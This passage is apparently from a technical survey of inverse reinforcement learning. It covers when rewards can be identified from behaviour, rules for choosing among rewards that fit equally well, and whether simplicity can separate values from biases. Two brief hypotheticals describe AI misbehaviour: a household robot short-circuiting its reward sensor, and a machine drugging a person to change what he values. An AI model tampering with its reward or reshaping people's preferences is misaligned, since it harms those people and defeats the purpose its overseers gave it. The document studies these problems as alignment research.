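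Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward is usually enough to determine that reward up to an added constant, if the agents have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates that this fails when one can get the same new reward by shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second. This is impossible in the corridor. If s₁ has potential a for the patient agent and b for the impatient one, the reward for entering the goal changes by −a and −b, while the reward for staying in s₁ changes by −0.1a and −0.5b. Both pairs match only if a and b are zero. The same argument then rules out a nonzero potential at s₀.

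The theorem requires the observer to know both discount factors and to know that the agents have the same reward. In practice, the environments must also differ enough for the estimate to be reliable. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 satisfy the theorem's condition, but they are so close that small errors in the estimated policies would cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can help in a similar way, because an agent with three steps left chooses differently from one with thirty. For environments without randomness, Kim and colleagues (2021) showed when a deadline identifies a reward that does not change over time, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments. At the last step the future is known, so the policy determines the reward except for one unknown number per state. Choices at earlier steps can determine those numbers if the agent can distribute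 its time among the states in enough different ways. One obstacle is a fixed cycle of states. If a worker alternates between day and night shifts whatever she does, adding c to the reward of every day shift and subtracting c/γ from the reward of every night shift changes none of her choices.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to shrink the set of rewards that fit is to assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Adversarial IRL (Fu et al., 2018) trains one network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and trains the imitator to make the two harder to tell apart. The first network contains a reward term and a separate shaping term. If the reward term takes only the state as input, it cannot easily represent the shaping, so the learned reward should still work when the environment changes.

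Cao and colleagues found that the conditions for this guarantee were imprecise about the role of actions, and corrected them. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. If the transitions are deterministic, or each state offers enough different actions to separate its possible successors, then a true state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links join all the states. With random transitions, the requirement about actions is essential, because watching an agent that has only one action reveals nothing about its reward, even if the transitions link every state.

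The corridor passes this test, because s₀ leads to s₀ or s₁, and s₁ leads to s₁ or the goal. The observer would correctly infer that the agent values the goal, but only because the assumption is true. An agent that didn't value the goal but disliked standing still could behave identically, and the method would wrongly infer that it valued the goal. With more actions per state, behaviour can sometimes contradict the assumption, because the state-only reward must then satisfy more equations than it has free values. This is an advantage over using a penalty to choose among tied rewards, since no behaviour can contradict the penalty's choice.

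### Entropy in the policy is not a penalty on the reward

The entropy term in many IRL methods is part of the model of the agent, though it can look like a complexity penalty. In maximum entropy IRL, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) chose the highest-entropy distribution over paths among those that match the expert's average features. This determines how random the agent's behaviour is for a given reward, but does not make one reward more probable than another, which is why Choi and Kim could describe the method as having a uniform prior. Jeon and colleagues (2021) extended IRL to other convex regularisers of the policy, which are also part of the model of the agent.

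The formula for R above shows the same thing, since changing λ rescales log π but leaves v as free as it was. More generally, Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different rewards can share an optimal policy, even though entropy regularisation makes the optimal policy for each reward unique.

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used both kinds of term in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They worked with a cost c, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and with the occupancy measure ρ, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action. Their method adds a convex penalty ψ(c) to IRL and then finds the best policy for the inferred cost. They proved that these two steps together amount to solving one problem,

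minimise over π: −λH(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E),

where H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ψ*(d) is the largest value of Σ c(s, a)d(s, a) − ψ(c) over all costs c. The cost has vanished from the problem. What began as a penalty on costs has become a measure of how far the imitator's behaviour is from the expert's. With ψ(c) = α‖c‖², for example, ψ*(d) is ‖d‖²/(4α), so a heavier penalty tolerates a larger mismatch. With no penalty at all, the imitator must match the expert exactly.

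The guarantee concerns behaviour and implies little about the cost. In the version that Ho and Ermon recommend, a classifier is trained to separate the imitator's actions from the expert's, and its output serves as the cost. Once the imitation is perfect, the best classifier gives every action a probability of one half. The cost is then the same everywhere, so it carries no information about what the expert wanted.

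### Rules for picking one reward

If the observer has no further evidence and needs a single reward, she has to choose v by some rule. Economists often normalise the reward by setting the payoff of one reference action to zero. In the corridor, setting the payoff of staying to zero recovers the true reward. Setting the payoff of going forward to zero instead gives a reward of −0.09 for staying in s₀, −0.10 for staying in s₁, and zero for the goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also uses a normalisation to select one reward from those that fit equally well. A normalisation guarantees a unique answer, but that answer is the true reward only if the chosen payoff really is zero.

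*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes averaging the rewards that fit. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy with the smallest average shortfall is also the best policy for the average reward. The paper first shows that under a natural prior, uniform over all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, some policies are more likely than others to be optimal before any data arrive. In the corridor, this prior gives going forward from s₀ a 61% probability of being optimal, because going forward lets the agent then choose between s₁'s two actions, and the better of two random options tends to be good.

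Their alternative limits the size of values and advantages instead of the size of rewards (an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state). Every policy that the agent might show then has equal weight. The average reward, or centroid, has a simple formula:

- For a perfectly optimal agent, it is 1 for the agent's own action in each state that the agent visits, and 0 for other actions there.
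- For an entropy-regularised agent, it is log π(a | s).
- For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it is the logarithm of π(a | s) divided by the probability of the most frequent action in s.

Setting v = 0 in the result of Cao and colleagues gives the formula for the entropy-regularised agent, up to scale. All futures are then worth the same, so the agent's choices depend only on the immediate reward.

Lazzati and Metelli show that, if the planner is right, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. They also bound how much data an observer needs to estimate the centroid. The optimality guarantee does not extend to new environments. In one simulation on a 10 × 10 grid, they reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. Planning with the centroid mostly repeated the expert's old actions, which would be the wrong generalisation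 if the expert had wanted to reach a particular place.

Belomestny and colleagues choose v so that the reward has the smallest weighted sum of squares. They first estimate the policy, optionally with a complexity penalty to limit overfitting, and then select the reward. This usefully separates limiting overfitting from choosing among rewards that fit equally well. They prove that the estimated reward converges to the least-squares reward as the record grows, and that for smooth problems no method can converge faster by more than logarithmic factors. These results don't, however, bound the distance to the true reward. They also show that the rule gives the most probable reward under a Gaussian model centred on zero, which provides error bars that depend on the assumption that rewards are small.

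The table applies several rules to the corridor, assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1. The earlier L2 calculation held the potential of s₀ at zero, whereas the least-squares rule lets that potential vary and here weights all four choices equally.

| | Forward from s₀ | Stay in s₀ | Enter the goal | Stay in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest L2 norm, potential of s₀ held at 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
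| Least squares, potential of s₀ free | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Smallest L1 norm, potential of s₀ free | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Centroid | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.10 |

The last three rules all favour small immediate rewards, so their near agreement is not evidence that the agent dislikes waiting. A small penalty for each delay can produce the same behaviour as a large reward at the end.

Outside knowledge gives a better reason to prefer one reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a prior guess ĉ at the agent's cost. If the expert is optimal, they return the cost closest to ĉ among those that make the expert's behaviour optimal. If the expert may be making mistakes, they minimise

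α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the expert's expected cost under c − the lowest achievable cost under c).

A larger α gives more weight to the guess ĉ and less to the expert. The algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best value of this objective. Whether the resulting cost is the true one depends on ĉ, which has to come from a source other than the expert's behaviour, such as market prices.

Junca and Leiva tested the method on a simulated shop that paid 3 to order each item and 0.5 to store it, and sold it for 15. The expert kept too little stock, as if storage cost 8 and ordering cost 5. The prior guess was 4 for ordering, 2 for storage and 14 for the selling price. With α = 0.1, the method inferred 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. Its policy was optimal except at the five highest stock levels, but the inferred storage cost was more than four times the true value and the inferred selling price was still close to the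 guess. When the expert was optimal and the guesses were increasingly wrong, the inferred costs moved further from the true ones. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the observer knows the planner. Skalse and Abate analyse how far the agent can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward becomes wrong, which depends on the kind of error. A wrong β is mostly harmless, because it only rescales the reward. The Boltzmann model is also robust to many other patterns of noise. Under this model, the agent's most frequent action in a state is always the best one, so if that is true of the real agent, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies in that environment.

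An error in the discount factor is more serious. Suppose the observer of the corridor knows that staying earns no reward, and fits the two remaining rewards. If she correctly assumes γ = 0.9, she infers 0 for leaving s₀ and 1 for entering the goal. If she assumes 0.8, she infers 0.05 and 0.5, so the agent seems to like leaving s₀. If she assumes 0.95, she infers −0.1 and 2, so the agent seems to dislike it. Each version fits the behaviour perfectly, so the data cannot reveal the error. With either wrong value, the true reward is not among the candidates that fit, so no penalty can select it.

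Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Potential shaping explains why. An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves the same if 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to its reward, however large Φ is. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 expects behaviour to stay the same when 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is added instead. The two terms differ by 0.01Φ(s′), which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be.

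Some agents do not discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) distinguishes naive agents, which do not foresee that their preferences will change, from sophisticated ones, which do. Each type has its own form of potential shaping, so an observer who mistakes one type for the other will be wrong about which differences between rewards she can ignore.

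## Algorithmic information theory: can simplicity separate values from biases?

An observer who assumes the wrong planner infers the wrong reward, so she might try to infer the planner as well. But many combinations of a planner and a reward explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve this problem, even if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which they consider the most general formal version of Occam's razor. They prove part of their argument, but the rest is a conjecture and much less secure.

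### One policy, many explanations

A man exercises every morning and watches television every evening. Mornings and evenings alternate whatever he does, so only the immediate reward of each choice matters. The observer knows his policy π exactly, so she can't learn anything more by watching him.

A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the man's behaviour if p(R) = π. Most people would probably say he values exercise at both times of day but gives in to temptation in the evening. His reward is then 1 for exercise and 0 for television, and his planner picks the best action in the morning and the worst in the evening. This is the intended pair, the one that fits human judgements about when people act rationally.

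Behaviour alone does not favour one reward over another, since for any reward and any policy π, some planner produces π from that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in their Theorem 1 with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. As part of the same theorem, they show that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward, so behaviour hardly restricts the planner either.

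Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate pairs out of π alone:

- The indifferent planner p_π ignores the reward and returns π. Its partner is a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is R_π, which gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is −R_π.

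"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" defines the negative of any planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs in (−p)(−R) therefore cancel, giving p(R). So every planner-reward pair (p, R), including the intended one, has a counterpart (−p, −R) with the opposite reward and the same behaviour.

| Pair | Morning reward: exercise, television | Evening reward: exercise, television | Action the planner picks | Implied mistakes |
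|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | best in the morning, worst in the evening | evening |
| Mirror image of the intended pair | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | worst in the morning, best in the evening | morning |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | π, whatever the reward | none |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | best | none |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | worst | both |

### What a wrong guess can cost

The ambiguity would matter less if acting on the wrong reward did little harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a discouraging result about how much harm it can do. The paper studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways, such as a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to IRL, where an unknown planner distorts the evidence about the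 reward much as an unknown fault would.

The regret of a policy π under a reward R is the value of the best policy minus the value of π. For every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward).

To see why, suppose a machine acts on the man's behalf. Let M and m be the highest and lowest values any policy can reach under R, and let V be the value the machine reaches. If the true reward is R, the machine's regret is M − V. If the true reward is −R, the best possible value is −m and the machine gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R that maximises M − m gives the theorem.

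If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the machine can lose at most 2 on each of the man's choices. Any fixed schedule risks losing the full 2 each time, because the true reward might be −1 for everything on the schedule and 1 for everything else. Tossing a coin before each choice loses at most 1 per choice on average. The theorem implies no method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

This is a worst case over every conceivable reward, and neither paper presents it as surprising. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS saw little novelty in this step of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper and advised them to emphasise the argument about simplicity.

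### What the proof establishes

The usual way around such results is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and the corresponding prior gives x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)). A short program can output a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

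K depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that length can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a condition that excludes languages rigged this way.

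Their condition concerns four conversions, which turn a pair (p, R) into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair for the same policy, or into its mirror image. To get the greedy pair, for example, a program runs p on R to obtain π, defines a reward of 1 for doing what π does, and adds a planner that maximises that reward. In an ordinary programming language, each conversion takes a few lines of code. A language is c-reasonable if none of the four adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair. They leave it to intuition how small c must be.

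The proof is now short. Let (p*, R*) be the simplest of all the pairs compatible with π. The first conversion turns it into the indifferent pair, so

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p*, R*) + c,

and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three are therefore within c bits of the minimum. The mirror image satisfies K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. Since the mirror image of the mirror image is the original pair, the inequality also holds the other way round, and the two complexities differ by at most c.

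The strength of "within c bits" depends on the size of c. A difference of 10 bits makes one pair about a thousand times more probable than another, and a difference of 100 bits makes it about 10³⁰ times more probable. The theorem thus allows the intended pair to be overwhelmingly more probable than all the degenerate ones. The NeurIPS reviewer who saw little novelty in the regret bound made a related complaint about an earlier draft, in which the constant could be large and had no upper bound.

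In most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the constant doesn't matter because enough data will outweigh any fixed number of bits. But compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so more data can't outweigh the constant here, and the choice of language may be the only thing that favours one pair over another.

### The conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that Occam's razor picks a wrong reward also requires their Conjecture 9, that the intended pair is clearly more complex than the simplest one. They don't try to prove it, since a proof would need a formal definition of the intended pair, and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They describe their arguments for the conjecture as mostly qualitative.

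One argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In anchoring experiments, asking people to think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods. A full planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some formal support for the idea that values are complicated too, by giving a lower bound on how much information a reward must carry about the true reward to be safe to optimise.

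But the man's policy is also complicated, for the same reasons. The conjecture requires the intended pair to be more complex than the policy. However complex human values or biases are, their complexity alone doesn't show this.

A better argument is that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. In the example, an observer who knows the policy still has to decide which of the man's two choices are mistakes. There are four answers, "neither", "both", "evening" and "morning", and they correspond to the greedy pair, the anti-greedy pair, the intended pair and its mirror image. With n choices there are 2ⁿ answers, and an arbitrary pattern of mistakes takes n bits to describe, while "never" and "always" take almost none. The complexity of the intended pair is thus roughly

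K(π) + K(pattern of mistakes | π),

where the second term is the number of extra bits needed by someone who already has the policy. Conjecture 9 amounts to the claim that this term is large. Armstrong later made this the centre of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which holds that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour.

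Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim with evidence that people's judgements about rationality vary. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the pattern of mistakes depends on who is judging, and even on how the question is framed, it seems unlikely to follow from the policy.

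They also point out that philosophers, economists and others have searched for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to values. Economists' theory of revealed preference, for instance, derives preferences by assuming that people choose rationally, but someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

### When the intended pair is the simplest

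These arguments overlook an important possibility, which is that the intended pair might itself be the shortest way to produce the policy.

Suppose the man faces 1,000 dilemmas like the one about exercise, each once in the morning and once in the evening. He takes the better option in the morning and the worse one in the evening, and the list of better options has no pattern. Writing out his 2,000 choices takes 2,000 bits. A program can produce them in little more than 1,000 bits by storing the better options as his reward and adding a planner that reverses his choices in the evening. This is the intended pair, and no program for his policy can be much shorter. The indifferent and greedy pairs have to contain π, and the shortest way of writing π uses the same 1,000 bits and the same reversal. Those pairs are no simpler than the intended pair, apart from the constant, and may be slightly longer,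 so Conjecture 9 is false for this man.

The example also shows the flaw in the argument from extra information. If the intended pair is the shortest program for π, someone who has π can find it by running all programs of the right length in parallel until one outputs π. The only extra information needed is that length, which takes about 30 bits for a policy whose complexity is a billion bits, plus a few more bits if several programs of that length output π. A pair can therefore reveal biases that are difficult to infer from the behaviour, yet be only slightly more complex than the behaviour.

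This also weakens the argument from past failures. The search procedure is short to write down but would never finish in practice. Philosophers and economists have failed to find a short method they can use, which is poor evidence that no short method exists.

The mirror-image program, however, is unaffected. It stores the 1,000 worse options as the man's reward and reverses his choices in the morning. On this account, he wants to watch television and exercises in the morning only because he feels he ought to. The two programs are almost the same length, so an observer using a simplicity prior can infer that the man's morning and evening choices conflict, but not which of them show what he wants.

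Whether the two extra minus signs appear in the original version or its mirror image depends on convention, so a search for the shortest program would not necessarily eliminate the mirror image. Control engineers usually describe a controller by a cost and a procedure that minimises it. If that cost is read as a reward, the same code describes an anti-rational planner with the opposite goal. Nothing in the program determines whether its numbers measure what the agent wants or what it wants to avoid, so this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if Conjecture 9 is false.

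We do not know whether real people resemble the man with 1,000 dilemmas, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not consist of a planner and a reward. It might instead simulate the physics of the world and specify where the person is. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people complete patterns learned from their society, and that rational choice is one of the norms they can learn. The paper claims that this account is simpler than theories with a built-in reward because it needs fewer basic assumptions. But fewer assumptions do not guarantee a shorter program, since the learned patterns could take many bits to describe. If something like this account is right, an observer who found the shortest program would still have to decide which parts of it count as values.

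The same applies to a trained agent. The shortest program for its policy might consist of the training code and data. That program could well contain a reward function, but the function would be part of the process that produced the agent, and the agent might not pursue it.

### The parallel with physics

Another objection is that if this argument discredits Occam's razor for preferences, it should discredit it for physics, where most people trust it. Physicists also explain a history of events E with a pair, the initial conditions C and the laws L that turn C into E. This pair has degenerate alternatives too. The initial conditions can be empty and the law can be "E happens", or the initial conditions can be E itself and the law can do nothing. Both alternatives are within a constant of the simplest pair's complexity.

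The objection is right that a degenerate rival within c bits is not by itself a reason to give up on simplicity, which is why so much depends on Conjecture 9. But people need different things from the answer in the two cases.

All the pairs predict equally well. A physicist who only wants to know E can use any of them, and an observer who only wants to know what the man will do tonight can use any pair that produces π. The division into two parts matters when someone wants to change one part and keep the other. If the Moon were twice as heavy, the tides would be higher, but the law "E happens" would still give the same tides. An observer who wants to help the man needs the division because she has to ask what he would do with the same reward and a better planner.

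Physicists can test how they separate laws from initial conditions by applying the same laws to new initial conditions in each experiment. A law that ignores the initial conditions soon makes wrong predictions. But an observer can't give a person a different reward function and watch the same planner act on it. Paying the person to pursue a known goal comes close, but only if the observer assumes that the person really wants the money.

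Physics also has descriptions that differ only by a swapped sign, but there the swap is harmless. Exchanging the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge changes no prediction and no answer about the Moon. A helpful machine, however, should act differently if the sign of a person's reward is swapped.

Physicists also probably don't get their results from simplicity alone. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) examines the ideal method of prediction built on Kolmogorov complexity. It questions whether any actual predictor has an objective preference for simplicity, and argues that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions. Physicists presumably make such assumptions too, but experiments can expose the bad ones.

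### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and the greedy pair looks wasteful. To find the best action it computes R_π for each action in turn, and each time it has to run the whole policy. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that charge for running time t as well as for the lengths of the planner and the reward:

Kt = length of p + length of R + log t,

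KT = length of p + length of R + t.

The indifferent pair runs π only once, so neither measure penalises it much. In the greedy pair, the planner can read the reward's source code. If the code has the form "return 1 for whatever this policy does", the planner runs the policy once and copies its output. With this trick, the greedy and anti-greedy pairs are only slightly longer and slower than π. Under Kt the trick is hardly necessary, since even with 1,000 possible actions the repeated runs add only about 10 bits.

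Penalising just one component makes matters worse. If only the reward is penalised, the zero reward scores best. If only the planner is penalised, the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be, and the reward copies the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a new one that splits the policy between them. For example, the planner could exercise in the morning whatever the reward and be greedy in the evening, with a reward of 1 for evening television. Theories that compare the simplicity of a goal with that of the policy take a different approach and need separate treatment.

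Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an early version of the argument. In an introduction to it, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive, but not a proof, for ordinary regularisation, the kind of penalty that IRL methods actually use.

His caution seems right. A method with a fixed Boltzmann planner can't represent the indifferent planner, and with a reward of zero it predicts that the man exercises on only half the mornings. It avoids the degenerate pairs because of its assumption about the planner, not because of its penalty. If the planner is instead a large neural network learned together with the reward, and only the reward has an L1 penalty, the network can memorise the policy and the reward can fall to zero, which gives the indifferent pair. Researchers who try to learn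 biases from data therefore have to constrain the planner in some other way, for example by starting it close to Boltzmann rationality.

The negated reward, −R, is an even bigger problem for ordinary penalties than for Kolmogorov complexity. The L1 norm and the sum of squares are exactly the same for R and −R, so these penalties cannot be used to choose between them.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that researchers already know regularisation does not guarantee the true reward, but that regularised methods still perform well enough and have some guarantees. The reviewer also noted that the paper contains no experiments with people. Both points are fair, and the first is a good reason to keep using these methods for imitation. But good imitation does not help someone who wants to know what a person values, because every pair in the table imitates the man perfectly.

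The theoretical case for regularisation has the same limit. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* justifies trading fit for simplicity as a means to reliable learning, with guarantees that performance on known data carries over to new data. Compatible pairs fit both equally well, so such guarantees give no reason to prefer one pair over another.

### Normative assumptions

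People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they could not have learned from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's claim that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

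The main example is a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls rather than folds. Perhaps she wants to win money and thinks Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

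Even if we could look inside Alice's head, we would need normative assumptions to infer what she wants. Suppose she follows a procedure that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. She then seems to want the money. If the procedure instead estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. Both conclusions assume that a certain quantity in her brain is her estimate of her chance of winning. They also assume that she acts to bring about what she wants. Otherwise, the first procedure could belong to someone who wants to lose and reliably picks the wrong action. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they seem so natural.

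Watching Alice play other hands would probably help, especially hands in which she knows Bob's cards, but it would rely on similar assumptions. Asking her would rely on them too, because her answers are also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

Even complete knowledge of the procedure sometimes doesn't settle what an agent values. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button. The switch might force an agent that likes the first button to act against its wishes, free an agent that has always liked the second, or change what the agent likes. An agent that learns raises a similar problem, because a change in its behaviour could come from better planning or from a different reward.

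*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares such judgements with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat an object as a rational agent to predict what it will do. The paper proposes a broader stance, in which we treat the object as having preferences that it may pursue badly. On this view, the division into planner and reward is part of how we describe the agent, and we should not expect a shortest program to reveal it.

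A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious normative assumptions would be enough. For example, when someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, we can reject any reward on which he would rather have been stabbed. Armstrong replied that particular rewards are easy to exclude, but that very many wrong ones would remain, and that excluding them all would amount to specifying the right reward by hand.

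The commenter has a point, since one assumption can rule out many rewards. If each choice has two options, assuming that people are right more often than wrong removes half of all patterns of mistakes, including one from nearly every mirrored pair. But it keeps the greedy pair, under which nobody makes a mistake, and it doesn't settle the case of the man who exercises, because he is wrong exactly half the time on both accounts. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests giving a collection of psychology research to a machine that already understands human concepts, and telling it to take the findings as roughly true. The instruction might be short, but only because the machine would already have learned so much about people.

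The assumptions may have to do more than make a wrong explanation improbable. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can change the person whose reward it is trying to maximise. Suppose a man's life is worth 0.1 a day to him, and a drug would make him hum all day, which is easy. The machine assigns a 99% probability to his reward staying the same and the drugged man merely pursuing it less well, so that his days would be worth 0.092. It assigns the other 1% to humming becoming what he values, at 1 a day. Giving him the drug then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.092 ≈ 0.101, slightly more than the 0.1 from leaving him alone. The machine can also search for the drug that makes this sum largest, so even a small probability on the wrong explanation may lead it to do harm.

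## Theories that compare the simplicity of a goal with that of the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner and a reward as one package and ask which package is shortest. Other theorists ask whether an observer should ascribe a goal at all, and answer that she should only if the goal gives a shorter description of the behaviour than a direct description would. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) develops this idea from Dennett's intentional stance. A stone's parabolic fall is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". For the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the goal of winning at Go is much shorter than the policy network, which consists mostly of a long list of weights.

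### Why limiting the reward's complexity is not enough

Suppose we accept a reward only if it is not much more complex than the policy it explains. Every policy π still has a reward that passes this test. π is optimal for the greedy pair's reward R_π, which gives 1 for doing what π does, and R_π passes because K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + c.

We could instead require the reward to be much simpler than the policy. But if a planning program of length P can compute the optimal policy from the reward R and a description E of the environment, then

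K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + P.

Once we count the environment and the planner, the goal never gives a shorter description than the policy's own shortest program.

### A courier in bits

A courier works in a town of 1,024 junctions, laid out 32 by 32. At every junction she takes the next street on the quickest route to the depot. Travel times vary, so there is only one quickest route. The observer already has a map with the travel times.

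A table of the courier's choices takes 2 bits for each of the 1,023 junctions other than the depot, or 2,046 bits. The position of the depot takes 10 bits. If a route-finding program takes 1,000 bits, the planner and the goal together take 1,010, about half as much as the table. In a 16 × 16 town the table would be shorter, at 510 bits against 1,008 for the planner and goal. In a 64 × 64 town the table would take 8,190 bits against 1,012. A larger town makes the table much longer but hardly changes the length of the goal's description.

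Describing the behaviour by its goal saves fewer bits if the goal leaves some choices open. If all streets took equally long, the courier could take either of two streets at 961 junctions and arrive equally soon. If the courier's choices between them had no pattern, the observer would need one more bit for each of these junctions. The total would rise to 1,971 bits, only 75 fewer than the table.

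A table is also a poor standard of comparison. The planner and goal together form a program for the policy, so the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, given the map, is at most 1,010 bits. The goal is shorter than this only if we leave out the planner. The goal then takes 10 bits and the behaviour 1,010, and the difference of 1,000 bits is the length of the planner.

Simple behaviour does not by itself indicate a goal. A courier who always takes the first street on an alphabetical list has a very simple policy, but no goal describes it more briefly than the rule itself.

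### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, requires that simple policies cannot achieve the goal equally well. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ over environments such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here U is the discounted total of a reward, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The relative entropy D(ζ₀‖ζ) penalises beliefs ζ that differ from ζ₀. Without this penalty, an observer could explain any policy by saying that the agent expects a disaster if it does anything else.

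If we take the map as given and assume that no shorter program finds equally quick routes, the courier has a g of 1,010 − 10 = 1,000 bits. A reward of zero gives a g of about zero or less, because every policy does equally well, including one that takes only a few bits. The reward R_π also gives about zero, because π does as well as itself, so g is at most K(π) − K(R_π), and R_π contains all the information in π.

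Kosoy also has a version that counts computing time and memory. It takes the logarithm of the time, so that a brute-force search over n bits counts about as much as writing down n bits. The version above does not need this, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable and an ideal agent that uses it can outperform every computable policy. Such an agent has infinite g. If an agent runs on a finite program, its g can exceed the program's length by at most a constant.

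Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a successor to this measure and compares it with Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is a policy's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes Kosoy's measures by at most a constant, which is an improvement, but the constant can be large enough to matter. In a language with a built-in route finder, the courier's planner takes only a few bits, and her g falls from 1,000 to almost nothing.

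*PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, describes a later version that scores each utility function by how rarely a random policy does as well:

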